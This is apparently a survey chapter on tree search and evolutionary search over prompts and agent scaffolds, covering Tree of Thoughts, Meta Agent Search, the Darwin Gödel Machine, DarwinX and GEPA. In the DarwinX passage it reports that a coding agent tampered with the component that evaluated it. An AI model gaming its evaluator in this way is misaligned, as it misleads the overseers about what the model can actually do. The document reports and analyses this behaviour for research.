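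The tree's 25-point lead over the best of 100 chains is too large to be luck, but its exact score is less certain. A later rerun at breadth 5 solved 69% of puzzles instead of 74%, because GPT-4's output varies randomly. The tree cost about $1.00 per solved puzzle, compared with $0.96 for the 100 chains and $0.39 for the 100 direct answers, so its advantage was solving puzzles the others missed. A more efficient tree search, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), reports 81% on Game of 24 from the better of two runs, with 15,300 tokens (short pieces of text) and less text overall than Tree of Thoughts.

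Yao and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-4 was weak. Tree of Thoughts helped much less where a single chain of thought already worked. On a sample of GSM8K arithmetic problems, chain of thought scored 86% and Tree of Thoughts 90%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the scores were 82% and 83%.

### Is it evolutionary?

Tree of Thoughts and prompt evolution both generate candidates, score them and keep only the best, a method known in evolutionary computing as truncation selection. EvoPrompt's genetic version, for example, keeps the best $N$ prompts among parents and children. Tree of Thoughts also has a kind of descent within each puzzle, since each partial solution contains all of its parent's steps.

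But a child in the tree is its parent with one more step added, and the inherited steps never change. The search therefore has no crossover, and no mutation in the strict sense. It can abandon a mistake but not repair it, and it can't combine the good halves of two solutions. Yao and colleagues came closest to mutation when they had GPT-4 revise the passages from the writing task, which raised the average coherence grade from 7.56 to 7.91 out of 10. They suggested that refining old thoughts could be a third way of generating new ones, but they didn't include it in the search they tested.

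Tree of Thoughts also carries nothing over from one task to the next. After solving 1 1 1 8, the program discards the tree and starts the next puzzle with the same handwritten prompts. Fernando and colleagues therefore group it with the prompting methods that people design by hand, and contrast it with their own method.

The scores also measure different things. Promptbreeder can test a prompt on real questions because the prompt is complete, but a judge of partial solutions has to predict whether they will succeed.

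Tree of Thoughts as published is therefore a heuristic search method, not an evolutionary one. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes it in the terms of that older field. The partial solution is a state, the prompt that proposes steps is a successor function, and the judge is a heuristic, a rough estimate of how promising a state is. Yao and colleagues compare their method to A*, a classical algorithm that uses such an estimate to decide where to look next. The version that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level is a beam search. Prompt evolution shares with Tree of Thoughts the problem of picking winners by an unreliable score.

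### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make the search fail by rejecting a good branch. In the 1 1 1 8 puzzle, suppose all three verdicts on 1 2 8 had been "impossible". The four copies of 1 1 8 would have taken four of the five places, and 1 2 8 would have tied with two dead ends for the last place. If 1 2 8 lost the tie, the search could no longer solve the puzzle, however well the judge did later.

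The risk of discarding a good branch grows with the number of steps. If there is one good branch and it survives each cut with probability $q$, it survives $T$ cuts with probability $q^T$. If $q$ is 90%, the branch has a 73% chance of surviving three cuts and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Keeping more candidates raises $q$, which is probably why breadth 5 did much better than breadth 1.

GPT-4 made this kind of error in the crosswords, where it rejected some correct words because they were rare. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues switched off pruning, the search found the full solution in 4 of 20 crosswords, including 3 that the pruned search had failed to solve. It returned only one of those four solutions, however, because it did not identify the others as the best it had found. Pruning still improved the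 program's overall score, from 41.5% of words correct to 60%, because the unpruned search spent its limited number of steps on hopeless branches.

A judge can also accept a bad branch, and generating more candidates makes this more likely. This is the winner's curse within a single problem. If each dead end has a 5% chance of being wrongly rated "sure", the chance that at least one is rated "sure" is 40% with 10 dead ends and 87% with 40. In Game of 24 a false "sure" does limited harm, because the error shows up in the arithmetic a step or two later. Essay plans can't be checked this way. In one run of the writing task in the *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* tutorial, the judge's five votes split 3 to 2 between two of the five passages, so one changed vote would have reversed the result.

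How good the judge has to be depends on the task. In Game of 24, when Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as judge but kept GPT-4 as generator, success fell only from 74% to 64%. When GPT-3.5 generated the steps and GPT-4 judged them, success was 31%. Generating good equations was evidently harder than judging them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise found that a larger model helps more as generator than as judge.

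Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested tree search on database queries using an artificial judge that had access to the correct result and reversed its score at a rate they could set. When the judge was at most 80% accurate, tree search did worse than sampling a few complete programs and taking the one with the highest score. It began to do better at around 90%. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to score a correct and an incorrect program, gave the correct one the higher score 76% of the time on two sets of database queries and 94% of the time on GSM8K, so it was accurate enough only on GSM8K's school arithmetic. Their tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it completed each partial program before scoring it.

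In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often a search discards good partial solutions when the judge is a verifier, a network trained to score them. They tested two small models on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They counted a partial solution as good if the model, completing it 4 or 16 times, reached the right answer at least once. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, there was a step at which the model produced good partial solutions and the verifier kept none of them.

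Yu and colleagues then varied the number of candidates for the first step, up to 256. With more candidates, more problems had at least one good first step, but the verifier's success at keeping a good one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap between having a good step and retaining it, but did not close it even when 16 were kept. Small searches beat plain repeated sampling, but larger ones fell behind it, and by more on the difficult or unfamiliar problems that search is supposed to help with.

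Some proposed repairs treat the judge's score as a noisy measurement. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) has the model compare partial solutions two at a time instead of scoring each alone. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) accounts for how uncertain the judge's values are. On the same 100 puzzles, it raised success from 37% to 42% at breadth 1 and from 56% to 65% at breadth 5, though gains of that size on 100 puzzles could be partly luck. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) combines the scores of several verifiers and also tackles repeated states, such as the four copies of 1 1 8. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the effect of imperfect verifiers on beam search as still lacking a principled account, and sets out to provide one.

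### Search and models trained to reason

In 2023, GPT-4 needed an outside program to make it consider alternatives. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can try an approach, detect a problem and go back within one long chain of thought. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and analyses when it saves effort. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with three options, only one of which is right. A random attempt at the whole solution has a 1 in 59,049 chance of success, while a solver that detects each wrong step immediately needs to try at most 30 individual steps. Between these extremes, how much effort is saved depends on how well the model recognizes where it went wrong. A long chain of thought therefore still needs a good judge, but the judging now happens inside the chain.

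Adding an explicit search has had mixed results. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran beam search with eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A wider beam never helped. With DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam held more than two candidates, and with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B it stayed level or declined. But the search ranked candidates by the probability the model assigned to the text, and no judge checked whether the reasoning was sound, so the result is stronger evidence against using probability as a score than against tree search in general.

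Small models can gain a lot from a trained verifier. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 came close to the 32-billion version on three mathematics benchmarks when a verifier guided its beam search. Neither is a reasoning model. *SEER* (2025), a tree-search method for writing code, averaged 75.6%, compared with 73.0% for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and took less time. The paper calls the comparison not entirely fair because the two systems learned from different data. None of these experiments tests the original method, with a prompted judge, on a strong reasoning model, so they don't show how much Tree of Thoughts itself would add there.

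One practical advantage of an explicit tree, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, is that it records which branches the program expanded and which it pruned, so a developer can find where a good one was lost. Separate branches may also explore more widely than one long chain. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts outperformed sequential ones by the same model across Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and attributed most of the gap to weaker exploration in the sequential attempts. Independent attempts provide this wider exploration without a tree, and they let the judge evaluate only complete solutions.

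## Evolving whole agent scaffolds

In Tree of Thoughts, a person decides in advance when the model proposes steps, how it judges them and when the search backtracks. Promptbreeder always applies its two prompts in the same order. Scaffold search can change the procedure itself because each candidate is a program. The language model that writes the program can reword prompts, but it can also add a tool or write code that keeps notes between steps, retries after an error, or runs several copies of a model and has another copy pick the best answer.

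### What changes when the candidate is a program

A program can crash, get stuck in a loop or return its answer in the wrong format, whereas even a bad prompt produces answers that the search can score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In its run on a software benchmark, only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit files, which an agent must do to solve any of the tasks. A few test tasks usually reveal failures like this, and the error message helps the model repair the program. But it may take hundreds of questions to show that a prompt is slightly worse than its parent.

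Generated code also acts on the computer that runs it, so researchers run candidates in isolated environments with time limits.

Scoring a program is often expensive. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, spent about $300 on a 30-round search over question-answering agents, or $10 per new agent. Most of the money went on running the agents rather than writing them. Testing coding agents can cost far more. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that it costs $350 to test one agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Sixty tasks from Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises in several languages, cost about $5 with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini. Their search produced 80 agents, while a Promptbreeder run makes 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations. A scaffold search therefore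 has fewer candidates to choose from, but its developers have a strong reason to test each one on very few tasks.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues call their algorithm Meta Agent Search. A meta-agent is a language model that programs other agents. Theirs works within a framework of fewer than 100 lines, which already contains the code for calling a model and formatting prompts. The meta-agent writes a single Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. Each search goes through the same steps:

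1. The program fills an archive with hand-written agents and their scores. These include chain of thought, self-consistency, and a debate between several copies of the model.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, names it and writes its code.
3. The meta-agent reviews its work twice. It first compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough, and looks for mistakes. It then checks the code again against a list of common errors.
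4. The program runs the new agent on the selection set. If the agent crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and corrects the code, up to five times.
5. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive and starts the next round.

In this method, the meta-agent is given the archive and chooses what to build on, with no rule for selecting parents. A new agent doesn't have to beat an incumbent, so weak designs stay in the archive as possible sources of ideas. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls the general pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate" and finds it in other systems that design agents.

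In a search on ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, the meta-agent combined ideas from several earlier designs. The best agent's feedback procedure used round 5's varied feedback, round 11's reviewers for particular qualities such as simplicity, and round 12's simulated human feedback. Hu and colleagues compare this to crossover, although the algorithm has no crossover operator.

One agent from the science search shows what a program can do that a prompt can't. Four copies of the model, with the roles of physicist, chemist, biologist and generalist, each answer the question. Critics with the other three specialities then review each answer, the four copies revise their answers, and a final call chooses among them. The agent uses 21 model calls per question, compared with one for plain chain of thought.

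Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the meta-agent, which wrote the agents, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run them. The table gives the agents' test scores. The reading score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The first row gives the best score in each column from seven hand-written agents.

| Method | Reading | Mathematics | Mixed subjects | Science |
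|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written agent | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| OPRO (prompt only) | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive at the start | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but those in the other two columns are 3 to 4 points, about the same as the margin of error on each score. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the questions in those two columns, and that no scaffold could supply it. In the last row, without the hand-written examples, the mathematics score is 14 points higher. Hu and colleagues think the empty archive encouraged more varied designs, but the difference could also come from chance variation between searches.

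On ARC, the best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-written one. Some of that lead is probably luck, because Hu and colleagues ran every agent they had found on the 60 test puzzles and picked the three with the highest scores. The ranking also changed with the model. The agent that came first with GPT-3.5 scored 5.0% with Claude Haiku, below a hand-written agent at 6.3%. With Claude Sonnet, the agent that had come third scored highest, at 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-written agent.

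### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search, the meta-agent improves other programs but never changes itself. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) modifies its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this about a practical coding agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues test each change on a benchmark instead.

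The search starts from a simple agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite an entire file. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in a copy of its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

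A high-scoring agent is more likely to become a parent, but less so once it has many children. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ children that can still edit code, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, one that solves 40% and has none, and one that solves 20% and has none. The program picks them with probabilities of 24%, 65% and 11%. The rule moves the search away from the current leader once it has had several tries, and every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance.

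To save money, the program tests agents in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent first gets ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. On Polyglot, an agent must solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks to get the larger set of 50. Ten tasks are so few that this rule can easily stop a good agent. The eventual winner scored 38%, and an agent with a 38% chance of solving each task would pass only about a third of the time.

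After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a leading human-written open-source agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The search used those tasks to rank its best agents, so the 50.0% is a selection score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the first agent and the best agent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 selection tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The selection tasks therefore overstated the gain by 7.5 points.

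The improvements were mostly practical. The winning agent on SWE-bench could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It also checked its solution and retried up to three times if it had changed nothing or only test files. None of these changes is specific to one problem report. But the o1 model that proposed improvements received the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so information about the answers could have entered the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

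They also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The evidence for an archive is strong, since the version without one made almost no progress. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child scored lower than its parent, so a search that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage. The evidence for self-modification is weaker. The 10-point gap on Polyglot is probably not chance, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no such repeats on SWE-bench, where a full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The full system also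 had a larger budget than the versions without self-modification or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 per run.

How well the gains carry over to other models depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, the agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the agent evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 33.3%. Most of the Polyglot gain therefore disappeared with the change of model, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence of general improvement.

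Like Promptbreeder, the DGM can't alter all of its own search. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM's parent rule relies on the assumption that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a 2025 system from the Saudi university KAUST, estimates an agent's potential for improvement more directly, from how well its descendants do. It takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley and his idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the HGM's central measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as the combined performance of an agent's clade.

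Suppose agent P solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its three children solve 7, 8 and 9. Agent Q solves 10, and its two children solve 13 and 14. The DGM's formula gives P a slightly higher weight than Q. In total, P's clade succeeds in 36 of 80 attempts (45%) and Q's in 37 of 60 (62%). HGM would therefore favour Q, whose children outperform it.

HGM chooses a clade by Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each clade based on its results so far and picks the clade with the highest value. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible values, so it is sometimes chosen even if its average is low.

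Pooling also makes the estimate less noisy, because it uses all the tests on a branch and not just one agent's. But it helps only after an agent has had children, because until then the program has only the agent's own score. HGM proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of the measure would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's ideal machine. In practice, that value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the program has to estimate it from the existing ones.

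### Programs for a single problem

Program search can also be used to solve a single problem instead of to build a reusable agent. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), the best-known example, a person supplies a starting program and scoring code, and language models repeatedly rewrite parts of the program. One result was a method for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the established method. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra, so its score is exact.

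ShinkaEvolve, which the company Sakana AI published later in 2025, tries to find such programs with fewer attempts. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones before scoring them, and it learns during the search which of several language models writes the most useful changes. It found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after testing about 150 programs. ShinkaEvolve has also used the same algorithm to search for agent scaffolds for competition mathematics, where the score is only an estimate.

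Coding agents can also modify themselves for a single task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a software problem.

### DarwinX and the scaffold optimizers of 2026

Scaffold searches in 2026 usually start from an agent that already works well, so a new candidate can easily break something. The searches differ in what they can change and in how they guard against such breakage. *Raven* (2026) describes two. Growing Harness keeps the model and its tools fixed and revises the rest of the scaffold using records of earlier runs. Its optimizer also uses evaluators' comments and error reports that the finished agent won't have. HarnessBank keeps a stock of reusable parts from earlier scaffolds, sorts failures into categories, recombines the parts and checks the result before accepting it.

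*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system more fully. The system evolves the scaffold of Monet, an agent owned by the software company Salesforce. DarwinX's developers wanted to avoid two problems. A search that follows a single lineage depends too heavily on its early edits, and an edit that helps with one kind of task often harms another.

Each round begins with a parent from the archive. A language model proposes a small addition to the parent's prompts, tools, stored knowledge or control code, aimed at a task the parent fails. To write the addition, the model reads a successful run by another agent if Monet has never solved the task, or compares Monet's successes with its failures if Monet solves it only sometimes.

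The program then runs the child several times on each of a set of tasks. For each task $t$, it subtracts the parent's success rate from the child's to get a change $\Delta_t$, and computes

$$g = \sum_t \Delta_t, \qquad R = \sum_t \max(0, -\Delta_t).$$

The net gain $g$ must be positive, and the total loss $R$ must not exceed a fixed tolerance. Suppose a parent and its child each attempt three tasks three times. The parent succeeds 3, 2 and 0 times, and the child succeeds 3, 1 and 3 times. The net gain is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3, so the child passes if the tolerance is at least 1/3. Another language model then reads the evidence and decides whether to promote the child. A promoted child can steer the search only after passing further tests, including a check that it still solves the tasks its ancestors solved.

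DarwinX usually chooses the next parent by lineage gain, the sum of the net gains along a candidate's line of ancestors, and picks the confirmed candidate with the highest. Sometimes it picks from the wider archive instead. It uses lineage gain because candidates face different subsets of tasks, so their raw scores aren't comparable. But since the program admits only positive gains, lucky measurements would accumulate along a lineage, and the repeated tests have to remove them.

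The program also tries to merge lineages that solve different tasks. It adds their separate edits to the scaffold of a common ancestor and keeps the result only if it solves every task that any parent solved.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues report these scores for Monet before and after evolution.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks for the search | Tasks for the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
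| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 89 | The same 89 | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 41 others | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| TerminalWorld | GPT-5.5 | 94 | The same 41 | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| WebArena-Infinity | GPT-5.5 | 300 artificial | 1,260 real | 43.5% | 93.0% |

Zhang, Dai and colleagues make clear that the Terminal-Bench result is a score on the selection set. They attribute the whole 7.7-point gain to the scaffold, but their results list the original Monet at the model's default effort setting and the evolved one at high effort. To argue that extra computation doesn't explain the gain, they point out that another agent, Terminus 2, reached only 78.0% at a still higher setting. Terminus 2 has a different scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show how much the original Monet would have gained from more effort.

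On TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, the score on the tasks used during the search rose from 50.5% to 100%, while the final agent solved 68.3% of the held-out tasks. Both models solved three more of the 41 held-out tasks after the search, which is encouraging but a small gain. With GPT-5.5, evolved Monet was still behind Terminus 2, at 61.0%.

The 49.5-point gain on WebArena-Infinity, which has tasks in web applications such as email and invoicing, is much too large to be chance, and the search never used the real tasks. But Monet was originally a coding agent and started far behind GPT-5.5 with an existing browser scaffold, which scored 86.1%. Most of the gain brought Monet up to that level. The original agent had also taken many shortcuts, such as tampering with the part of the system that evaluated it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues counted such runs as failures, and evolution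 reduced them from 293 to 17, so the higher score did not come from more cheating.

The best Terminal-Bench scaffold also scored 84.2% on SWE-bench Verified without further changes, compared with 80.8% for a reference scaffold. The reference wasn't the original Monet, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

There is little evidence so far that merging lineages helps. On TerminalWorld, the merged agent solved 28 held-out tasks, while the best of the four specialized agents solved 27. On WebArena-Infinity, the program rejected every merge it tried, and all the gains came from a single lineage of edits.

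### How the methods compare

Methods that search for reusable agents differ most in how they treat weak candidates. Meta Agent Search and the DGM keep weak but working agents as possible sources of improvement, while DarwinX keeps them in the archive but limits which ones can be used to produce new agents. Independent researchers have since re-tested such searches to see whether they beat giving the original agent more attempts.

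| Method | What the search edits | Who edits it | How it chooses parents | How it accepts a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | A function that answers a question | A fixed meta-agent | The meta-agent reads the archive and decides | Adds it to the archive after debugging, whatever its score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | The parent agent, from a suggestion by another model | At random, favouring high scores and few working children | The child must run and still be able to edit code |
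| Huxley-Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | The parent agent | Thompson sampling on the results of each agent's clade | Adds it to the tree of agents and judges it by later results |
| AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve | Usually a program for one problem | Several language models | From stored programs, favouring high scores | Scores it with code that checks the solution, often exactly |
| DarwinX | Prompts, tools, stored knowledge and control code | A language model that reads records of runs | Usually the highest confirmed lineage gain | Net gain, limited losses, then repeated tests |

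## How candidate pools grow and stay diverse

A search that keeps only its best candidate tends to stop improving early. Every new candidate is a rewrite of the same parent, and the search has already discarded weaker candidates that might have led to better ones.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which candidates to rewrite in their prompt optimizer, *GEPA*. When it always rewrote its highest-scoring candidate, it found one improvement and spent the rest of its budget failing to refine it. Across four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this greedy rule raised the average test score from 48.8% to 54.9%. GEPA's own rule, which spreads its attempts over more candidates, reached 61.3%. Keeping the four highest-scoring candidates gave only 54.0%, so a larger pool isn't enough by itself. The top four may be closely related and fail on the same tasks.

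Good rewrites also become rarer as the search goes on. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran searches in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they came from. A greedy search has to find these few improvements from a single starting point, and it may reject the ones it finds if the current instruction's score is partly due to luck.

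### Filters, islands and archives

A similarity filter rejects a new candidate that is too close to one already in the pool. Typically, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The program then compares two lists $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

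which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With a threshold of 0.95, a filter would probably reject "Solve this problem step by step" if the pool already held "Solve the problem step by step". Near-duplicates use up no evaluations if the filter runs before scoring, as in ShinkaEvolve. But a filter of this kind measures wording, and two prompts that differ by one word can behave quite differently.

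Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. A prompt that does well early can take over its own island, but it reaches the others only by migration. AlphaEvolve uses islands for programs. *C-Evolve* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) uses three islands for prompts, with a migration rate of 10%. It keeps at most ten prompts on each island and deletes the worst when there are more. After a run on IFBench, a benchmark of following precise instructions, the best prompts from the three islands emphasized different things. One ranked the constraints by importance, another had the model state them before answering, and the third had it check the points where failure would matter most. Separation makes such differences more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since the same trick can arise independently on two islands.

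An archive can also keep the best candidate of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the best-known method, MAP-Elites. The designer chooses some features and uses them to divide the possible candidates into cells. For example, grouping prompts by length (short, medium or long) and by whether they include worked examples makes six cells. A new prompt competes only with the current occupant of its cell, so a long prompt that scores 70% can't displace a short one that scores 60%. This also limits the archive to six prompts. However, the designer has to guess which features matter. GEPA avoids this guess by recording which candidates do best on each task.

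### GEPA step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) improves the prompts in a system that makes one or more language-model calls, while the model weights and control code stay fixed. Each call with its own prompt is a module. The developer supplies tasks, a scoring function and a budget measured in rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. Besides a number, the scoring function can return text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed requirements.

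GEPA divides the tasks into a feedback set, from which the model learns, and a selection set. It scores the starting system on the whole selection set and then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent at random from the candidates that do best on at least one selection task, excluding those that another candidate beats overall in a sense defined below.
2. It picks one of the parent's modules, taking them in turn, and draws a minibatch, a small batch of feedback tasks.
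3. It runs the parent on the minibatch and records the reasoning, tool calls, outputs, scores and written feedback.
4. A language model reads this record with the module's current prompt, works out what caused the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the child, the system with the new prompt, on the same minibatch. If the child's average score is no higher than the parent's, GEPA discards it.
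6. If the score is higher, GEPA runs the child on every selection task and adds it to the pool with a record of its ancestry.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

One of Agrawal and colleagues' systems answers questions that need two Wikipedia searches. The prompt for the second search began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query". GEPA's final version is a page long and includes guidance that the first search often covers only one of the things the question asks about, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the question concerns the Madeira archipelago but the first search found the population of only a small parish there, the model should search for the archipelago's population.

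The minibatch gate in step 5 is a weak test, but it needs few rollouts. A minibatch of three takes six, three each for the parent and child. Suppose the parent solves 60% of all tasks, and parent and child succeed or fail independently. A child that is just as good passes 34% of the time, one that is 10 points better passes 44% of the time, and one that is 10 points worse passes 25% of the time. The real gate probably lets more children through, because the model that wrote the child has just read about the parent's failures on those same three tasks. A child that passes can still do worse than its parent on the full selection set, as Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA*.

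Chen and colleagues try to make the feedback more useful by replacing at most one task in the minibatch with one that targets a known weakness of the parent. At equal budgets, this gave higher average selection scores on six benchmarks. Choosing the entire minibatch for difficulty and coverage had produced better candidates early in the search, but the advantage didn't always last.

### Choosing a parent by hand

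The rule in step 1 uses the idea of a Pareto frontier. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. GEPA finds the best score on each task, lists the candidates that achieved it, and removes any that another listed candidate dominates. If $f_k$ is the number of tasks on which a remaining candidate $k$ has the best score, its chance of becoming the parent is

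$$p_k = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

In this invented example, four candidates have attempted five selection tasks, and 1 means success.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 3/6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 1/6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 2/6 |

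A and B share the best score on tasks 1 and 2, A and D share it on task 3, C alone solves task 4, and D alone solves task 5. A dominates B because it solves everything B solves and task 3 as well, so GEPA removes B from the draw. That leaves A with three tasks, C with one and D with two. A greedy search would always choose A, but GEPA can also choose C as a parent despite its low average, because C may contain an idea that the others lack.

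Suppose GEPA draws C and the reflection produces a child, E, that solves tasks 1 and 4. E dominates C, so GEPA drops C from the draw, and the chances of being drawn next become 3/7 for A, 2/7 for D and 2/7 for E.

B and C stay in the pool. GEPA excludes them as parents so that it doesn't use rollouts on candidates whose strengths exist elsewhere, but deleting them would save almost no compute, because scoring them takes the most compute and is already done. Keeping every candidate also preserves the lineages and matters for the final choice when tasks have graded scores. For example, five specialists might each score 1.0 on a different one of five tasks and 0.5 on the rest, while a sixth candidate scores 0.8 on all of them. The sixth is never the best on any task, so it can't become a parent, but its average of 0.8 beats the specialists' 0.6, so GEPA would return it. This can't happen when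 scores are only 0 or 1, because a candidate that solves a task always shares the best score on it.

The frontier is sensitive to luck because one rollout usually decides each entry in the table. If every candidate had a 5% chance of solving task 4, C's success would be no evidence that its prompt was better than the others, but C would still get a sixth of the draws. Lucky successes become more likely as the number of candidates grows, as do false "sure" verdicts in Tree of Thoughts.

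### GEPA's test results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They compared it with MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimizer. On Qwen, they also compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The scores come from separate test sets.

| Benchmark | Qwen: start | Qwen: GRPO | Qwen: MIPROv2 | Qwen: GEPA | GPT: start | GPT: MIPROv2 | GPT: GEPA |
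|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
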